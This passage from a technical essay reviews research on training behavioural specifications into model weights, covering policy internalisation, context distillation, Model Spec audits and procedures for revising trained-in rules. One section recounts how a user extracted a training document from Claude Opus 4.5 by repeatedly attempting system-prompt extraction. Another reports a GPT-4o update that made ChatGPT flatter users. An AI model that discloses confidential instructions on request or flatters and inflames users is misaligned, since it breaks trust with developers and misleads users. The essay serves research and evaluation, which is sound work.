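Qwen3 improved further when trained on reasoning it had generated itself. With 30,000 of these examples and the matched data, it reached 58 percent, while its prompted version reached 53 percent. Training on four policies at once worked about as well as training on each separately.

Replacing the policy with its identifier made the input up to 97.3 percent shorter. The reduction was largest for the most complex policies, which are the longest. Liu and colleagues assume that other software will pick the right identifier for each request. A general specification has no such identifier, so a model that has absorbed the specification must recognise from the request alone which rule applies.

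The researchers also tried the method on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with more realistic policies. Qwen3 completed 27.0 percent of the retail tasks with the policy in its prompt and 28.7 percent after training, when its input was about 35 percent shorter. The retail test has 115 tasks, so the difference is two tasks. The language model that sorted the rules found every complex condition in τ-bench's policies, but only 60 percent of the factual rules and 55 percent of the behavioural ones. A rule that this step misses gets no matched training data, and an overall success rate would not show that the rule was missed.

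### Quoting, changing and replacing the policy

Liu and colleagues then tested the trained models in three other ways. In the first test, the model answered questions about the policy, such as how to calculate a certain value, and a language model graded the answers. In the second, they named the policy in the prompt and said that parts of it had changed. In the third, they put a completely different policy in the prompt. The table gives Qwen3's scores at a depth of three, trained on the matched data and then on the worked examples.

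| Test | Prompted model | After 1,000 worked examples | After 30,000 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete tasks under the policy | 53 | 16 | 47 |
| Answer questions about the policy | 76 | 59 | 13 |
| Follow a partly changed policy | 53 | 9 | 25 |
| Follow a replacement policy | 53 | 7 | 5 |
| Follow general instructions (IF-Eval) | 44 | 44 | 43 |

As the model got better at applying the policy, it got much worse at describing it. A developer who chose between these models by asking them about the rules would have picked the one that completed a third as many tasks. Models trained only on worked examples scored zero on the questions, but the best of them completed 36 percent of the tasks.

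The loss of recall was avoidable. When the researchers mixed the questions and paraphrases into the fine-tuning data instead of training on them first, the model still scored 61 on questions about the policy after 30,000 worked examples, and it completed 42 percent of the tasks. If a model needs to explain its rules, the last stage of training should probably include some questions about them.

The replacement test showed a more serious loss. The trained model almost never followed the new policy, even though the full text was in the prompt and the untrained model could follow such a policy about half the time. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) cites evidence of a general trade-off, in which fine-tuning a model to do a task without examples in its prompt weakens its ability to learn from examples when they are provided. There may also be a simpler cause. The worked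 examples always had an identifier where the policy used to be, so training gave the model no practice in reading a policy and may have taught it to ignore one.

IF-Eval scores hardly changed, so they didn't reveal any of this. A stable score on a general test is therefore poor evidence that a model can still follow new guidance in its prompt. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025), which studies models that also handle images, tests this ability directly by keeping a policy's name and changing its conditions.

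### Learning from text in the prompt and in training

Liu and colleagues' models could lose the ability to describe a rule while getting better at following it. Conversely, other researchers have found models that can recite information but can't use it. Both results fit a broader pattern in which models generalise differently from text in their prompts than from text in their training data.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on the same material, mostly with Gemini 1.5 Flash. One dataset describes fictional celebrities, for example by naming Daphne Barrington and then the film she directed. The test gives the description and asks for the name. The model was almost always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning on it, because it then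 chose names that had appeared as answers during training.

The difference was smaller in other tests. The prompted model was still better at reversing comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". In a larger set of connected facts about 110 invented categories, fine-tuning alone led to some correct reversals because other facts supported the same conclusion. A smaller Gemini model did worse with the text in its prompt than after fine-tuning on some tests, including simple logical deductions. So a developer can't assume that the prompted version will generalise better, though it usually does.

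A second study, *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), trained small models from scratch on codebooks that each match 40 input symbols with output symbols. Some training texts list a codebook's definitions, and others use it to encode a message. For certain codebooks, the researchers included some symbols in the definitions but never in an encoded message. The models could recite the definitions of these symbols, and could encode the symbols when the definitions were in the prompt. Without the definitions in the prompt, they scored close to zero on encoding these symbols because they couldn't combine the definitions they had learned with their ability to encode.

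Putting the relevant text back into the prompt solved most of the problem, but only if the training data had included examples of using information from the same text. Without such examples, accuracy on the unused symbols was about 6 percent, even with the right definitions supplied.

### What this means for exceptions and priorities

A student model can easily learn to state an exception in a specification without learning to apply it. Suppose the records clause allows invented entries in a clearly labelled exercise. Even if every generated document about the clause includes this exception, the student may recite it and still refuse the trainer's request if no training conversation involves an exercise. A model with the clause in its prompt can read the exception when it applies.

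Large pretrained models do better than the codebook results suggest. Baines and colleagues trained AI dispatchers that could follow charter clauses they had only read about, but at best about half the time, so a developer couldn't rely on them to apply an exception learned this way.

Priorities between rules are harder still, because the number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the number of rules. A specification with 20 rules has 190 pairs. A prompted model can compare any two rules in the text, but a trained model may have been trained on only some of the conflicts, perhaps honesty against politeness but not the records clause against a user's demand for a table without blank cells. It may also have learned a priority in only one direction, so that it can state "The records clause outranks formatting requests" but not give a good answer to "What could make you ignore my formatting?"

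In their first study, Lampinen and colleagues addressed this by working out the consequences of the training documents before training. They put the documents in a model's prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and inferences that connect different documents, and added these to the training data. On most tests, a model fine-tuned on the larger dataset nearly matched or exceeded one given the documents in its prompt. For a specification, the developer would put the full text in a model's prompt and have it write cases on both sides of each exception and conflicts between rules that are likely to apply at the same time. However, the method did little for categories with only one fact in the training data, and the tests were multiple-choice questions about invented facts, not decisions about how to behave.

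The developer should hold some exceptions and conflicts back from the training data and use them for testing. If the student handles only the ones it was trained on, each new exception will need its own examples.

### Reading guidance back out of the weights

Anyone with a copy of a prompt can search it for an exception. Nobody can search a model's weights that way, so after training, the developer has to infer the guidance from the model's behaviour or ask the model about it. The developer can compare the results with the original document, but users and outside researchers often don't have it.

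In late 2025, Richard Weiss recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens from Claude Opus 4.5, which shows how much can sometimes be extracted from a model. Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, quotes his account. Weiss was trying to extract the system prompt on the day of the model's release. Claude models often made up sections when he did this, but this one kept including a section called "soul_overview". He regenerated the response ten times, and the only difference he saw was one missing parenthetical remark. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'* reports that Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" used in training.

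The recovery shows that a model's weights can retain guidance as highly detailed text even when no prompt contains it. The recovered text's length and lack of variation made it unlikely that the model had invented it, but a model can repeat an invention consistently, and it was Askell's statement that confirmed the text was genuine. Her wording leaves room for errors in the details. Comparing the recovered text with the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 can't reveal all of them, because the published version is later and much longer, and a difference might be an edit rather than a mistake.

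The recovery also doesn't show that Claude follows the document. The codebook models recited definitions they couldn't use, and some of the dispatchers quoted their charter and then picked the cheapest crew. Researchers have to test behaviour separately, using situations where a model that follows the document would act differently from one that doesn't.

If the model had failed to recite the text, that would have proved just as little. In Liu and colleagues' work, models that scored zero on questions about their policy still applied it in a third of tasks. A model may also have absorbed guidance that appears in no document, such as the tendency to mention goblins that OpenAI's models learned from a reward. An outsider who recovers a text like the one Weiss found can use it to write good test questions, but it may not cover everything the model learned in training.

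### Audits against published specifications

Once a company publishes its specification, others can check its models against it. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an automated audit of 16 models from six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. One model writes test prompts for each statement in a specification, the audited model responds, and a third model judges the response. The audit requires only that a company's model satisfy the company's specification when the company's own model is the judge. Failure is a clear sign of a problem, but a pass is less informative because the model and the judge may share the same misreading of a rule.

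OpenAI published its own audit, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), in March 2026. It uses 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one, the developer writes that the assistant only ever responds with a single haiku, and the user asks for three to choose from. The right response is one haiku. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response from 1 to 7, with the Model Spec and a short marking guide in its prompt. A response counted as compliant if the median of five grades was at least 6.

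| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models clearly did better than GPT-4o. Guo and Wolfe point out that some of this difference was expected, because the Model Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. GPT-5 Thinking scored 2 points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking, but that is about one standard error, and GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader. In theory, the grader needed only the Model Spec, but the marking guides made its grades more accurate, so even a strong model with the full Model Spec in its prompt doesn't always apply it as OpenAI intended.

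The audit has fewer than three conversations for each clause. A model that breaks a clause 20 percent of the time would pass all three tests about half the time, so the results can't show which individual rules a model has missed. Guo and Wolfe call the audit a "low-resolution view" and plan to add more prompts. The current prompts cover simple text conversations, with no agentic tasks or attempts to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often each situation occurs.

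Guo and Wolfe don't report how the same models score with the Model Spec in their prompts. Without that comparison, a score of 87 percent could mean that training failed to convey some of the rules, or that the rules are hard to follow even for a model that has them in its prompt. Running the 596 conversations again with the Model Spec in the prompt would distinguish between these explanations.

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation, argues that companies should report on every behaviour in their specifications. Chan cites OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3 Codex, which discusses avoiding destructive actions but doesn't clearly test whether the model pauses for approval when it should. Chan also wants companies to publish results from real use, since prepared tests can miss problems that appear only in very long conversations.

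Chan doubts the numbers will be easy to interpret. The difference between 95 and 98 percent may not mean much, and a low score may reflect a difficult goal rather than a lack of effort. Pressure to publish good scores could also lead companies to write vaguer specifications or leave out the rules that are hardest for their models to follow. A model would pass more easily on "Handle records responsibly" than on the records clause, but the dairy's buyer would learn almost nothing from the score.

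## Changing, overriding or restoring the instructions after training

OpenAI revised its Model Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four of the revisions, including one that added guidance on users who show signs of delusions or mania. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the fifth, which dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. The models don't reflect a revision until OpenAI trains them again, and the company acknowledges that this training can lag behind. It tries to write the Model Spec no more than about three months ahead of its models.

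### Editing a prompt and editing a model

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

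OpenAI could change the weights in only a day because it was going back to a model it already had. The rollback presumably also undid changes in the same update that were meant to improve ChatGPT's use of memory and recent data. Removing only the flattery from the weights would have taken another round of training and testing.

Conventional classifiers that screen content also have to be retrained when the policy changes, because they are trained on labels based on the policy and are never given the policy itself, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Models that are given the policy at run time avoid this retraining but use more computation. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16 percent of total computation.

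Once the records clause is in the main weights, switching it off for one customer requires a second model, a removable adapter, or an instruction in that customer's prompt that the model has learned to accept. Putting the clause back in the prompt seems easier, since the model has already learned it.

### Putting the original text back

In *When Context Returns*, Wang and colleagues tested what happens when a distilled model is given the original text again. They used on-policy distillation, building on Ye and colleagues' code, in 14 combinations of model and task. Eight combinations used system prompts for medical questions or for judging offensive text. Four used written hints for two grid games, Sokoban and FrozenLake, and two used general advice on solving mathematics problems.

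Their main measure is the harm rate. Of the questions a student gets right without the text, it is the share that the student gets wrong when the text returns:

harm = P( wrong with C | right without C )

Suppose a student answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without the clause. With the clause back in its prompt, it gets 8 of those 80 wrong but 8 of the other 20 right. Its accuracy is still 80 percent, but the harm rate is 10 percent (8 of 80).

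| Model and task | Original model with the text | Student without the text | Student with the text | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 79.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 43.0 | 51.8 | 40.6 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 75.8 | 63.8 | 52.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 63.4 | 61.7 | 61.6 | 15.9 |

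In 8 of the 14 combinations, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and caused a high harm rate. In the other six, the prompt either still helped, which suggests that the student hadn't fully absorbed it, or made little difference. The clearest example of the problem is Llama-3.2-3B, which answered 73.2 percent of the medical questions correctly with the prompt before training, but only 65.3 percent with the same prompt after being trained on it.

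The training loss allows this. Let p be the student's distribution without the text, p_C its distribution with the text, and q the teacher's distribution. On-policy distillation minimises KL(p ‖ q), which doesn't include p_C. Because p and p_C come from the same weights, every update that improves p also changes p_C, and the loss doesn't correct that change.

Dherin and colleagues' weight change, ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ/‖a‖², suggests one way this could go wrong. It replaces a prompt that shifts a layer's input from a to a + δ. If the prompt then returns, the layer computes

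(W + ΔW)(a + δ) = Wa + ( 2 + a·δ/‖a‖² ) · Wδ

When a·δ is small, the prompt's effect, Wδ, is applied about twice. A student already trained on "be cautious" could therefore become too cautious when those words are put back in its prompt. Ordinary training is more complicated. In one Sokoban model, the internal states with and without the text were closer together after distillation than before, which simple doubling wouldn't produce.

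Some of the reported harm is probably due to chance. On the medical and offensive-text questions, the models always picked the most likely token, so only the restored text could change an answer. In the games, they sampled tokens according to their probabilities, and they played each game once with the text and once without. A model that wins 64 percent of its games will lose some of those games on a second attempt even if its prompt stays the same. If the two attempts at FrozenLake had been completely independent, the harm rate would have been 47 percent, not far above the 41 percent in the table. Playing each game twice without the text would have given a baseline for these chance losses. The fall in FrozenLake wins from 63.8 to 52.6 percent is better evidence of damage.

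A small harm rate may also be weak evidence about distillation. The medical prompt for one model, Qwen3-8B, was just "You are a helpful assistant." Restoring that sentence still turned 3.7 percent of the student's correct answers into wrong ones. Wang and colleagues give no harm rates for the models before training, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed without distillation. They ran each experiment with a single random seed, and none of the texts was a specification of behaviour.

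### Keeping the two versions consistent

Wang and colleagues' remedy, no-context anchoring, adds a second term to the loss:

L = KL( p ‖ q ) + β · KL( p̄ ‖ p_C )

The bar over p means that training treats it as a fixed target. The second term therefore moves the student's behaviour with the text towards its behaviour without the text, not the reverse. The constant β, set to 0.5 in most cases, controls the strength of this effect. The method reuses the replies the student has already written and needs one extra pass through the model per training step.

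A small value of the new term limits how much the text can change. For any event A, such as giving the right answer,

| p_C(A) − p(A) | ≤ √( ½ · KL( p ‖ p_C ) )

where the divergence covers the whole reply. At a divergence of 0.02, restoring the text can't change the probability of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points.

The harm rate fell in 12 of the 14 combinations. The average across all 14 fell by 7.2 points, from about 13.9 to 6.7 percent. The share of questions that students got right both with and without the text rose by 5.3 points. Three of the game combinations account for about two thirds of the total reduction in harm. In the eight combinations with system prompts, which are closest to a developer's situation, the average harm rate fell from 8.4 to 3.5 percent. For Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions, it fell from 15.7 to 1.6 percent, and accuracy with the prompt rose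 from 65.3 to 75.3 percent.

The method failed to reduce harm in two cases. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student that had learned FrozenLake from a larger teacher, the harm rate rose from 5.6 to 13.3 percent, and the win rate with the hints fell from 86.5 to 70.1 percent. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the harm rate rose slightly, from 7.1 to 7.5 percent. In both cases the text still helped the student after ordinary distillation, so anchoring pulled its better behaviour with the text towards its worse behaviour without it. The same thing happened less severely to Llama-3.2-3B on offensive text, where harm fell but accuracy with the prompt dropped from 77.5 to 74.4 percent. A developer should therefore check that the student does at least as well without the text before adding the anchoring term.

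A more obvious remedy would be to train both p and p_C to match the teacher. When Wang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy with the medical prompt dropped to about 66 percent within ten steps before slowly recovering. This can fail because the student may learn different replies with and without the clause. Of the three possible replies about the dairy's log, it might settle on leaving the gap and explaining it when the clause is absent, and on calling the buyer when it is present. Both are close to the teacher by reverse KL but far from each other.

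Anchoring could also make a model harder to update. It trains the student to behave the same whether or not the original specification is in the prompt. If a developer later edits one sentence and puts the new version in the prompt, the student might ignore the change because the two versions are nearly identical. Wang and colleagues restored only unedited text, so their results don't settle this. It is worth testing because Liu and colleagues' models seldom followed a replacement policy in their prompt.

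### Overwriting an old rule

Snell and colleagues ran an early test of whether new training can replace an instruction already trained into a model. They assigned a number to each of four classification tasks. The teacher received a task's full instructions, while the student received only the number and the input. Once the student had learned which number meant which task, the researchers shuffled the numbers among the tasks and distilled again.

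They scored the student in two ways. The first was its accuracy when the number matched the task under the new assignment. For the second, they paired an input from one task with another task's number and counted how often the student gave the right answer for the task the input came from. A student that follows the numbers should score low on this second test, because the number refers to a different task.

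| | Accuracy with the right number | Accuracy with the wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with full instructions | 81 | not tested |
| Student before distillation | 49 | 48 |
| Student trained on separate inputs | 68 | 61 |
| Student trained on mixed inputs | 70 | 16 |

Both updates look successful in the first column alone. With separate inputs, each number appeared only with inputs from its own task. The student could ignore the number and recognise the task from the kind of text, so it did nearly as well with the wrong number as with the right one. With mixed inputs, every number appeared with all four kinds of text, so the student had to use the number.

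Suppose a software company has two versions of the records clause. Under the old version, the assistant leaves a gap blank and explains it. Under the new one, it enters the code "ND", for "no data", and explains that. Each customer's system prompt names the version the customer wants. If all the training examples for the new version come from a dairy and all those for the old one come from a hospital, the model can learn that dairies get codes and hospitals get blanks. A dairy that asks for the old version would then get the new one. To prevent this, the company should write training examples for the same requests under both versions, and test each customer's requests with the version the other customer uses.

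This was a small experiment on a 2022 model, with four tasks and arbitrary numbers. A specification is harder to overwrite in one respect, because its rules have reasons and connections to other rules, which a model may also have learned.

To delete a clause, the developer needs requests on which the clause used to change the answer, paired with responses from a teacher that was never trained on it. New examples that never mention records, for instance, would not train the model to stop applying the old rule about them. Snell and colleagues kept the teacher's weights fixed across updates, but they mention a variant by other researchers in which each student becomes the next teacher. That variant would be risky for a deletion, because the new teacher could reproduce the old clause's effects in the new training data.

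### What an update can erase

Training on a revision can also damage unrelated abilities. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) measured this while teaching models new facts. One of their datasets contains 5,000 invented news passages about changes in the world, with 500 multiple-choice questions.

Their method, Distillation via Split Contexts, needs no generated questions or replies. It cuts a document at several points between sentences. At each cut, the teacher reads everything before it and gives its probabilities for the next sentence, s. The student gives its own probabilities for s without the earlier text. The loss is the average over the cuts of

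KL( p₀( s | earlier text ) ‖ pθ( s ) )

The student can match the teacher only by learning the earlier text's content. One pass through each model gives all the probabilities needed for a document.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on the news passages. For each of the last three rows, the researchers tried several learning rates and chose the version that learned the most news while losing no more than about 5 points on each of the three older skills.

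| Training | News questions | Following instructions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Fine-tuning, at the rate best for news | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| Fine-tuning a LoRA adapter | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |
| Fine-tuning, limited forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| Earlier context distillation, limited forgetting | 32.1 | 79.4 | 49.2 | 82.3 |
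| Split-context distillation, limited forgetting | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the news halved the model's mathematics score. Lowering the learning rate prevented most of that loss, but the model also learned less of the news. This fits Piskorz and colleagues' finding that the learning rate strongly affects forgetting. The new method learned more news than any other method in the table and lost about 3 points on instructions and 5 or 6 on mathematics. Among the versions with limited forgetting, it learned the most in all eight combinations of model and dataset, although its lead on a smaller Qwen model was less than a point.

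Fine-tuning did the most damage to the skills that had improved most between the pretrained model and the finished assistant: following instructions, mathematics and code. Across seven tests, the correlation between the earlier improvement and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretrained state. Trained-in guidance is also added after pretraining, so an update about one clause may well weaken others, but the researchers didn't test this on rules of behaviour.

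The closest evidence on prompts comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that distilling a medical prompt into Llama-3.1-8B made the model substantially worse at judging offensive text. Anchoring prevented much of that loss. Mixing in earlier training data can also help. When Snell and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 addition problems together with about 65,000 examples from its earlier instruction training, its score on the earlier tasks went from 57 to 58.

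A developer can't rely on KL divergence to warn of forgetting. Models that moved further from the original tended to forget more on the news passages, but often forgot less on a set of biomedical documents. Each comparison had only six models, but testing the old abilities and clauses directly is still safer.

### Finding the training examples that are now wrong

A revision also makes some of the old training data wrong. Adding corrected examples without deleting the old ones leaves the model with contradictory targets, so it learns to give the old answer some of the time.

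In *Change-Provenant Supervision*, Salas (2026) used an invented set of rules to test ways of finding the outdated examples. Six amendments and 80 examples gave 480 combinations, and in 40 of them the amendment had made the example wrong. Searching for the amended values and similar surface details found 28 of the 40. Following direct references from examples to clauses found 24. Also tracing indirect links, such as from an example to a fact that depends on a clause, found all 40 and flagged only 16 that were still valid. Replacing every example under the amended document would also have caught all 40, but would have meant redoing 120.

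Indirect links matter because a clause can affect examples that never mention it. If the company expands its definition of a record to include meeting summaries, it has to revisit examples about summaries, even if nobody linked those examples to the records clause.

The links are only as reliable as the person or software that recorded them. When Salas removed one important link for each amendment, the search missed 6 of the 40. Checking every remaining example against the new rules caught all 6. If such a check takes little compute, a developer could run it first and use the links mainly to explain why an example has to change.

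Salas also compared two adapters for Qwen3-14B, one trained on the old answers and one on the new. Their training data conflicted on 32 cases, but with the rules removed from the prompt, the two gave identical plans on all 80 test inputs. Salas concludes that matching outputs don't prove that two models have the same training data. The outputs may also have matched because neither adapter learned the part of the rules that changed. After rebuilding the data, a developer should check that the revised clause changes what the model does.

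### A maintenance procedure

No study has followed a trained-in specification through several years of revisions. The steps below combine the experiments above with judgement.

1. Give each clause a version number. Store the version with every training example, along with the prompt that produced it, and keep the model's weights from before and after each update. This is judgement, although OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update within about a day only because it still had the previous model.

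2. Check all the old examples against the revised text, then regenerate the ones that fail. Salas's results support the checking, in one small artificial setting. They don't show that the rebuilt model behaves better.

3. Retrain from the weights that came before the old guidance, if they are available and the cost is acceptable. This is judgement, since nobody in these studies compared it with updating the current model. If the developer does update the current model, experiments support a low learning rate and a mixture of old and new data.

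4. Include examples in which a customer legitimately overrides a default. OpenAI separates hard rules, which neither developers nor users can change, from defaults, which they can. It requires an explicit instruction to override some defaults, such as objectivity, but lets a model infer a change of style from context. In the records clause, the ban on invented readings could be a hard rule and the sentence explaining a gap a default. The training data should then include a laboratory that wants gaps left blank without comment, and another customer that asks for made-up values and doesn't get them. Snell and colleagues' mixed inputs are indirect evidence for pairing the same request with different instructions. The rest is judgement.

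5. Test the model with no specification in its prompt, with the original text, with the revised text, and with a customer's override. Run the first condition twice if the model samples its replies at random, to see how many answers change by chance. There is good evidence that the first two conditions can give different results, and Liu and colleagues' experiments support testing changed text separately. A model that passes with the original text but ignores the revised one isn't ready for customers who write their own rules.

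6. Keep rules that change often in the prompt. OpenAI's experience shows how much faster it is to edit text than to replace a model, and in January 2026 the company used a system prompt to change GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality. Deciding which rules change too often to train is a matter of judgement. For the dairy, the rule against inventing readings could go into the weights, while the code for missing data and the buyer's phone number stay in the prompt.
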